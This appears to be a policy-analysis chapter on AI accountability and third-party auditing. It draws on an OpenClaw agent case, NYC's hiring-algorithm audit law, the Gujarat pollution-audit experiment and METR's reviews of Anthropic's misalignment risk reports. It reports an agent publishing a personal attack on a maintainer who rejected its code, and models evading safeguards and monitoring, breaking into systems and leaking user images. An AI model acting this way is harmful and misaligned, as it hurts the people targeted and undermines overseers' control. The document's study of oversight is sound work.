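### OpenClaw and the missing operator

In all the cases so far, a known company ran the agent. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that sometimes there is no such party. They use the term "constitutive AI unaccountability" for arrangements in which nobody can explain the conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences. They hold that no amount of effort will produce accountability unless the arrangement itself changes, whereas most writers treat gaps in accountability as obstacles that better standards or audits could remove.

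The framework is based on 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, 13 of them technical, seven legal and seven working on the social side of the technology. It covers 20 conditions that undermine accountability, each turned into a question, such as whether a specific person in the organisation is accountable for bad outcomes. Applying the questions to OpenClaw, free software that lets anyone run an AI agent on their own computer, revealed 17 of the 20 conditions.

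In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source programming library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. It had a human-sounding identity, with a blog and social media accounts, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The agent posted an apology and immediately went on submitting code to other projects.

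The score of 17 is less decisive than it sounds. Some questions would get the same answer for any AI system, however well its owner ran it. For example, no AI agent is a natural person or can learn from punishment as a person does. Nguyen and colleagues relied on three public sources and acknowledge that OpenClaw's unusual autonomy may have raised the count. They also collected the interviews for a broader project and did not design them to test this theory.

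Their own discussion also softens the claim. It places the conditions on a scale, from those that existing measures can fix to those that would need new rules or different incentives. Accountability is conceptually impossible only where it depends on capacities that the AI lacks, such as feeling remorse. Even then, they write, governments can make people liable regardless of fault or restrict where such agents may run. One of their interviewees compared this to suing the owner of a dog that bites you, but the difficulty in the matplotlib case was that nobody could find the agent's owner.

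Three measures would have helped there, and each has limits.

- Operator identification would do the most. If every agent had to carry a registration linked to a person or company, the maintainer would have known whom to complain to on the first day. But people run OpenClaw on their own machines and can modify it, so those with the most to hide could remove the registration. Websites would have to refuse unregistered agents.
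- Logs would show what the operator had asked for and what the agent did. This would distinguish someone who ordered the attack from someone who gave a vague instruction and went to bed. They would not show why the model wrote what it wrote, as OpenAI's trouble explaining its own agents suggests.
- Prompt notification matters most when the victim hasn't noticed the harm. The maintainer already knew about the attack, so it would have added little. In Australia it could have saved weeks, though only with somebody watching the inbox.

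Logs and standards don't determine who pays for the harm. OpenClaw has hundreds of contributors, and its licence disclaims all liability. OpenAI supplies models that some OpenClaw agents use, but takes no responsibility for what users do with them. Even if the operator is identified, they may be a student with no money. These are examples of the problem of many hands and of what Nissenbaum calls ownership without liability, and legislators can change the liability rules that permit them. So Nguyen and colleagues are right that logs and standards will not be enough, but their evidence doesn't show that no one could be held accountable when OpenClaw causes harm.

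### The demand for immediate disclosure

After the Hugging Face announcement, Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents. The Trump administration had preferred voluntary commitments. But on 9 October, Anthropic told the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, about what the task force called the "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The same day, the task force declared that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm, and that this was "not optional".

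Curi and colleagues point out that it named no penalties and no means of enforcement. It also did not define an incident, which matters because so many episodes could count as one. In late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes in which models had got past safeguards or tried to evade monitoring. Most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies, and some came from tests designed to provoke such behaviour. If companies reported them all at once, the important ones could easily sit unread, as OpenAI's email did in Canberra.

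The demand may also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents in its own records and reported them. The government then publicly rebuked it, using the word "fraudulent", although fraud normally implies intent to deceive. A company that never reviews its logs has nothing to report and risks no such rebuke. A duty to notify therefore needs to be paired with a duty to keep and review logs, and with a heavier penalty for hiding an incident than for having one.

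The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, or until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The task force discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, part of which will cover "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build the system through which companies will report incidents. Until Congress or an agency adds penalties, compliance depends on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the White House.

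The FTC can compel companies to answer its questions. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported its investigation on 30 September, and officials say the investigation began before OpenAI's July announcement. On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that these cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, that the agency will send demands to other organisations, and that it plans to make senior executives testify. These steps could lead to a lawsuit, but the FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

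With these powers, the FTC could compare what the companies told the public with what their engineers had written at the time, as the Royal Commission did with Robodebt. But its job is to protect consumers from unfair or deceptive practices, and few of the known victims were consumers. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had sent outside websites 53 images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT, some of which were still publicly accessible on those sites. The FTC could probably build a case more easily on those images than on the break-ins at Hugging Face or in Australia.

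## New York City's audit law for hiring algorithms

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to search their records and what to publish. New York City has tried to deny that choice to employers that use software to choose staff. Local Law 144, which the city council passed in late 2021, requires them to have the software tested for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. It was the first law to require such audits of commercial algorithms. Few employers have published anything, and outsiders can't tell how many of the others are breaking the law, because each employer decides privately whether the law applies to it.

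### What the law requires

An employer can use an "automated employment decision tool" for a job in the city only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it to agree.

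The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and, after two delays, began enforcing them on 5 July 2023. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job advertisement or per applicant.

The audit's main result is a set of impact ratios. Under the final rule from DCWP (2023), the auditor calculates the selection rate (the share of applicants who go forward) for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides it by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 30% divided by 50%, or 0.6. The auditor does the same for combinations of sex and race. The law doesn't require a test for age bias, so the 55-year-old woman who applied to the supermarket could not learn from an audit whether the tool marked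 down older people.

American employers usually compare such ratios with the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look closer. Local Law 144 sets no passing score. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that the city's guidance doesn't require employers to do anything about a bad result. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6, keep using the tool and still comply with the law, although other discrimination laws continue to apply. Local Law 144 relies on applicants, regulators and employers to react to the published figures, so it can't work if employers don't publish them.

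### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three ways a tool can meet this test under the city's rules: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including human judgement.

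Two supermarkets could therefore use the same software but face different audit requirements. A supermarket that interviews everyone in the top fifth of the ranking needs an audit, while one that tells its recruiters to give equal weight to the score, the CV and a questionnaire does not. If the second supermarket's recruiters in practice work down the ranked list, it is breaking the law, but only someone inside the company could know.

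Keeping a recruiter as the formal decision-maker is an agency strategy, and here it can help an employer avoid the audit as well as some of the blame. In Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, the journalist Hilke Schellmann says that companies escape the law by claiming some human involvement. The rules are stricter than that, since they can cover a tool that outweighs every other factor even when a person makes the final choice. But employers don't have to file their reasoning anywhere, and the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge it, so a weak claim may let an employer avoid the audit as easily as a good one.

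### Employers and vendors need each other's data

Most employers lease their hiring software from a vendor, often one based outside New York. The city can regulate employers within its borders but has little power over vendors elsewhere, so the law places all the duties on employers.

An audit of the supermarket's tool requires the software firm's scores and the supermarket's record of whom it interviewed. Neither company can produce the other's records, so each can truthfully say it is waiting for the other. The software firm breaks no rule by waiting, and the supermarket may be tempted to keep using the tool.

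An auditor doesn't automatically solve this problem. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data requirements and data reliability among the difficulties their audit firm faced when building software for these audits.

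The city's rules let employers rely on pooled data from users of the same tool, provided they contribute their own. This helps small employers, but a pooled result can hide a problem at one employer. A vendor's tool could average a ratio of 0.9 across fifty customers and still have a ratio of 0.6 at one of them.

### The survey of 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job applicant would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. After checking the students' finds and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

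These figures date from when the law was only four months old. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures are weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers email to applicants. They also found the search difficult, clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average, and may have missed documents that some employers had posted.

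Other early counts were also low. In the law's first months, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found published results from five companies. Columbia News Service later reported that a public tracker had found 25, two of which had since taken their audits down.

Wright and colleagues explain why the survey can't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell a breach from an exemption, so they call the result "null compliance". They list seven possible explanations for it, which have very different legal consequences.

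| Why an outsider might find no audit or notice | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It had an audit done and chose not to post it | Yes, if it uses the tool |
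| It sends its notices by email or post | Not for that reason |
| It posted the documents where few people would look | Possibly, since the summary must be conspicuous |

The employers' replies were inconclusive. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. That is a legitimate way to comply, but nothing on the employer's website distinguishes it from an employer that ignores the law.

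### Audits that employers paid for but didn't publish

The published audits look surprisingly good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. The tools might produce results this even, or the auditors might have measured badly. Employers may also have published the good results and withheld the bad ones.

Interviews with auditors support the last explanation. Wright and colleagues summarise a companion study by Lara Groves and others, in which people in the audit industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms said clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post it. Auditors have a commercial interest in stricter enforcement, and the summary doesn't say how many clients did this. Employers also choose and pay their auditors, which may affect the published results.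 One employer publicly posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, then removed it before the survey began and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

An employer has a financial reason to keep a bad audit private. Wright and colleagues calculate that the maximum fine is $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, and the employer pays it only if the city takes action. A published ratio of 0.6 could help federal regulators or rejected applicants bring a discrimination case that might cost far more. Applicants have sued over hiring software, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case against a vendor. A lawyer might therefore advise an employer that breaking the city's law is safer than publishing the audit.

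Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the published reports omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups. The exclusion has a statistical basis, because in a group of ten applicants a single extra rejection lowers the selection rate by ten percentage points. But it also allows audits to omit bad results for some of the people employers hire least.

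### How the city enforced the law

DCWP waited for complaints. A rejected applicant can't sue under Local Law 144, so she can only complain to the agency. To make a useful complaint, she needs to know that the employer used a tool and that it counted enough in the decision for the law to cover it. The notice is supposed to tell her about the tool, so a complaint is less likely if the employer doesn't send one.

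In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement and called that enforcement "ineffective". Hoodline (2026) reports that DCWP had received two complaints about hiring tools in that time. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's number for enquiries and complaints. According to DLA Piper, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

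DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of those who conducted them, the data and the way companies had posted the results. The agency had written an enforcement workbook for such reviews but hadn't used it or consulted the city's technology office.

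The 17 are only "potential" because the Comptroller's staff did not prove any of them. The choice of companies is more troubling. Timko and Schmidt explain that DCWP took all 32 from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had published audits. The review could therefore include employers that had posted flawed audits, but not employers that had posted none.

DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, review audits more carefully and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. Demonstrations could be especially useful, since watching a recruiter use the ranking is one of the few ways to check whether the tool is really exempt. But the agency declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, or to investigate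 all 17 potential violations.

### The agency's defence

Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the head of DCWP, defended the agency's work before the city council in June 2025 (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said that the bias audit was a new and undefined concept, that her agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and that Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration had passed the law in its last month without new resources. She said the agency had therefore taken an "education-first approach" and had not received a significant number of complaints. DCWP later told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

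The lack of expertise and money is a fair defence for a slow start. It is a less convincing explanation for 2025, because de Blasio had left office three and a half years earlier and the agency could have used the technology office's experts more. The small number of complaints proves little, because most test calls never reached the agency.

The agency has a stronger case when it says that a missing audit doesn't prove a breach. If only 5% of the employers in the survey used a covered tool, nearly all of that 5% might have been complying. Some employers also appear to have stopped using the software in New York, and Wright and colleagues think the law's best effect may be to make employers consider whether they need it. But the agency also lacks the information to show that most employers comply. Local Law 144 seems to have little force in practice, and its design makes it impossible to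 tell how many employers have avoided it.

### What the city changed in 2026

The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has given DCWP more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities, alongside pricing, subscriptions and worker protection, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

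New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. In May, Hoodline reported on a bill to create an AI office that would run an online complaint portal and recommend enforcement action. These measures could fix the misdirected phone calls and give the agency people who can read an audit, but they leave the decision about scope to employers.

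### Small repairs

The scope test needs repair most urgently, because every other duty depends on it. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This would end most of the uncertainty, but it would also require audits of tools that hardly affect decisions. A smaller change would keep the present test and require every employer that uses such a system to file a signed statement naming it and explaining why the law does or doesn't cover it. The city would then have a list of users, a specific claim to check, and a signed record of any false statement.

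| Design fault | Smallest repair | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide privately whether the law applies | A signed public statement from every employer that scores or ranks applicants by software | Employers may describe their procedures inaccurately |
| Vendors have no duty to supply data | A ban on using a tool unless the vendor's contract guarantees the auditor access | Small employers may have little bargaining power |
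| Employers can hide a bad audit | Auditors file every completed audit directly in a public register | Employers may avoid starting an audit |
| No result has any consequence | A written explanation and a retest when a ratio falls below 0.8 | Employers may aim for 0.8 and go no further |
| Small groups disappear from the figures | Combined data from several years or employers | Averages may hide local problems |
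| The agency waits for complaints | Yearly checks on a random sample, including employers that have posted nothing | The agency needs staff who understand the tools |

Wright and colleagues proposed the public register, though they would have employers do the publishing. Having the auditor file the results would stop clients from withholding audits they had paid for. Banning tools without guaranteed access would put pressure on vendors through their customers, whom the city can regulate. The city may need to clarify whether the agency can carry out random checks. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement.

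Employers would still fear that an honest audit could be used against them in court. Wright and colleagues discuss a "safe harbor" that would protect employers from liability for what they disclose. It would probably produce more audits, but it could also deprive rejected applicants of their best evidence, and a city can't grant immunity from federal law. Fining employers more for concealing an audit than for publishing a poor one would give them a reason to publish without depriving applicants of that evidence.

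## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Employers in New York choose and pay the firms that audit their hiring software, and some of these employers kept bad results private. Most audited companies choose and pay their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audited company hired the auditor directly in every audit market they knew of. An auditor who wants the same client next year has a reason to be lenient. The paper's field experiment in Gujarat, India, is the strongest evidence on how much this incentive affects audits and whether a regulator can fix the problem.

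### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories that were likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the factory's air and water, and report to the state regulator. The court also required audit teams to have scientific qualifications and be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

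Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the audit results were unreliable. Auditors and owners said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were presumably inventing at least some of their readings. The regulator hardly used the reports, and industry had even asked the court to abolish the audits because the regulator never followed them up.

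The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. For the first half, the experiment made four changes in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
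- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random fifth of the readings again, at the same spot and without notice, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per plant, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants that still chose their own auditors. The problem was clearest in the readings of soot and dust from boiler chimneys. The auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73% that they placed between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all the pollutants,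 they falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of the soot readings just under the limit, compared with 14% for the engineers. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported fewer readings within the limit under the new one, where someone else assigned and paid them. Most of the dishonesty therefore came from the way the market worked, and removing a few bad firms would not have ended it.

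About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution. The overall difference depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.14 or 0.11 if the highest readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

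The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants were the ones to cut pollution. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% when the plant exceeded it tenfold. Honest audits reduced pollution at plants that had reason to expect a serious penalty.

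### Why nobody can say which change worked

The sample was too small to test the four changes separately, so the experiment supports only the whole package. The changes also depend on each other. Auditors who received higher pay without any checks could have kept the money instead of spending it on measurements. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have brought auditors business, and that incentive would have worked against the re-measurement. Auditors assigned at random but paid the old price would have been unable to afford the measurements.

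There is some separate evidence on paying auditors for accuracy. Reported pollution at the plants with assigned auditors had been falling from season to season, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began. It didn't jump at the other plants. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so another change that season could have contributed. A government that copies only the cheapest part of the system, such as rotating auditors, can't cite Gujarat as proof that it will work.

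The regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. The experiment followed the audits for only two years, so neither it nor the statewide adoption shows that they stayed honest after that. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors they check. They also estimate, very tentatively, that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits.

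The new system did not make factories file their audits. Roughly three in ten plants in each group submitted no report in a given year, and the researchers suspect that especially dirty plants were avoiding the audits. New York has the same problem with employers that publish nothing.

### Inspecting the accountants

Congress adopted a weaker reform for American finance in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects those firms' work and can fine them, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also argued for making companies change auditors regularly, as Duflo and colleagues recount, but Congress did not require it.

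Inspection seems to improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom worked in countries that barred the board's inspectors. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients' profits also showed fewer signs of manipulation. Countries that admit American inspectors may differ from the others in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment would provide.

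More than twenty years of inspection have not made client-paid auditing reliable. In 2024 the inspectors judged that 39% of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion, down from 46% the year before. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors concentrate on riskier ones, and a badly supported opinion can still be correct.

### The White House accord

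On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. The commitments are voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the commitments provide for four layers of oversight, including internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by company boards, and that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

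The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's task force agreed on a timetable. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models by the end of the year. There is no penalty for missing the date. *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (中财网, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, says the companies must also publish a plan for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of the year, and set up minimum internal safety controls by the end of January. Reviews by company boards are also due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

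Each company therefore selects and presumably pays its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. Oddly, a company has to hire the auditor a month before it has to settle the minimum controls that an auditor would naturally check first. An auditor hired that early could help improve those controls, but would then be assessing its own advice.

Reputation may restrain AI auditors more than it restrained auditors in Gujarat. Six famous companies attract far more attention than several hundred textile mills, and an auditor that approved a model shortly before a disaster would lose a valuable reputation. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in a market with few auditors, but they point out that American finance had very few auditors and rating agencies, and that this was not enough to keep their reports reliable without a regulator.

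Anthropic will soon be subject to both financial and safety audits. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company has filed to sell shares to the public. The accounting board can inspect the firm that audits Anthropic's finances, but no comparable body inspects whoever audits the safety of its models.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside evaluators already examine AI companies, though no law requires it. The best known is METR, the non-profit that investigated the break-ins by Anthropic's models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside their companies, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

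METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an evaluator can achieve while the company controls access. Anthropic publishes reports on the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe, including through misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

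Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reaches that rating through a chain of claims, most of them graded in words rather than numbers. It calls severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour "very unlikely", and harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. That review may catch errors, but it can't count as independent scrutiny because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

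METR published its response in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the "low" rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A company that quotes only the agreement would leave out the most important point, that it depends mainly on limited capabilities, which offer less reassurance with every new model.

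The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review. It did neither, and METR made only small changes after hearing the company's comments. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such strong criticism to be published. But an evaluator working under a veto can publish a bad result only if the company agrees, and readers may never hear of reviews that a company blocks.

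In November METR published two more assessments of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This time it had much better access, and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything that mattered to the findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But it finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

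The greater access came with heavier censorship. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster, which is plausible because measuring how much AI speeds up research requires looking closely at the research. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it was and was not allowed to discuss. But no outsider can check whether the removed evidence supports those conclusions. A public inspector with a duty of confidentiality could check it without passing trade secrets to competitors.

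METR's record suggests that an evaluator can depend on a company and still criticize it. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic continued to work with METR afterwards. But a company that dislikes such criticism can meet the December deadline by hiring a more lenient evaluator.

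An outside evaluator can also improve a company's own checks. Anthropic came across the fourth break-in while preparing material for METR. It then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its rules on handling sensitive information.

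The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

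The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and the two accounts partly overlap. An employee can have a good reason to speak to an evaluator and still break a confidentiality rule while doing so, and AI companies have secrets they need to protect. But whatever happened, other employees now have reason to wonder what they may tell an evaluator, and the cautious ones will say less.

A written agreement could reduce this uncertainty. It could let the evaluator interview specified staff without managers present, state what those staff may disclose, and forbid the company to punish anyone who stays within those terms. The engineers in Gujarat needed such protection less because they could sample a chimney themselves, but an AI evaluator often can't know which records to ask for until someone inside the company explains what exists.

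### Audits in return for protection from lawsuits

Some proposals would reward developers who accept audits with protection from lawsuits. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI developers. As introduced, it gave certified developers a defence against some claims for personal injury and property damage.

There is a reasonable case for protecting companies from some lawsuits if they agree to be audited. Courts act after the harm, often years later, while an auditor can find a fault before anyone is hurt. A jury may know little about AI, and a company can't easily predict what a jury will consider careless. Fear of lawsuits can also make audits worse, because a company that expects its auditor's report to become evidence against it has a reason to keep the auditor away from the worst problems. If lawmakers can't make audits compulsory,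 protection from some lawsuits may be the only thing they can offer that would persuade companies to accept them.

In Gujarat, auditors reported that 93% of the plants met the legal limit for soot, but the engineers found 59% over it. If a favourable audit had protected a plant from lawsuits over soot, at least 52% of the plants would have had that protection while breaking the limit the audit was supposed to enforce. Their neighbours would have been worse off than with no audits.

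Legal protection also gives the client more reason to look for a lenient auditor, and the companies with the most to hide would gain the most from finding one. A certificate that could block a claim as large as the $243 million award against Tesla would be worth far more than any audit fee.

If an audit gave a company complete immunity, a court might never hear that the auditor had spent two days on the job and seen only what the company chose to show. A presumption that an audited company took reasonable care does less harm, because the injured person can try to disprove it. But she needs the company's records to do that, so the law should give her access to them. It should also remove the protection if the company misled the auditor, and limit it to the dangers the auditor examined. For example, an audit of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon shouldn't protect the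 developer when an agent deletes a customer's database.

Developers already get some benefit from audits without a new law. In a negligence case, a company can cite a thorough audit as evidence that it took care, and the claimant can try to show that the audit was poor. The court can then give a good audit more weight than a bad one, whereas a certificate that grants immunity protects the company equally however the company obtained it.

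Mowshowitz criticises a related bargain in a leaked draft federal bill written by Anthropic. The bill would have added some federal rules for AI but overridden significant parts of state law. He thinks it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because the public would have lost so much existing law.

A company can use an audit to deflect blame even when the audit brings no legal protection. It can pass a narrow audit and then answer every question about safety by pointing to it, much as makers of building products used misleading certificates before the Grenfell Tower fire. This is a policy strategy in Hood's sense, and it works best when few people read past the auditor's conclusion. METR's October review would deflect blame poorly among people who read it in full, but quite well among people who saw only a headline saying that METR agreed the risk was low.

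### What AI audits could copy from Gujarat

| | Gujarat's new system | AI companies under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays | A central fund, at a flat rate | Presumably the company |
| Who checks the auditor | Independent engineers, on a fifth of readings | Nobody named in the December timetable |
| Reward for accuracy | Higher pay in the second year | None announced |
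| What the auditor measures | Named pollutants, mostly against legal limits | "Safety", for which there is no agreed measure |
| Penalty for a bad result | Up to closure or loss of electricity | None announced |

The government could change the first two rows fairly easily. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors and pay them from it. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations can assess the most advanced models and each would need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need this kind of preparation. A public body could, for example, assign an auditor for three years and forbid the company to dismiss it. The companies would reasonably insist on security checks for anyone given access to their models.

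A deeper problem is that no instrument can measure misalignment the way one can measure soot. When an auditor in Gujarat reported 140 milligrams of soot per cubic metre, an engineer could test the same chimney ten days later and find 300. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. Two honest auditors could study the same records and disagree, so a regulator would struggle to tell a lenient auditor from an optimistic one, and could not calculate a bonus for accuracy. The auditor's independence matters even more because the findings depend so much on judgement.

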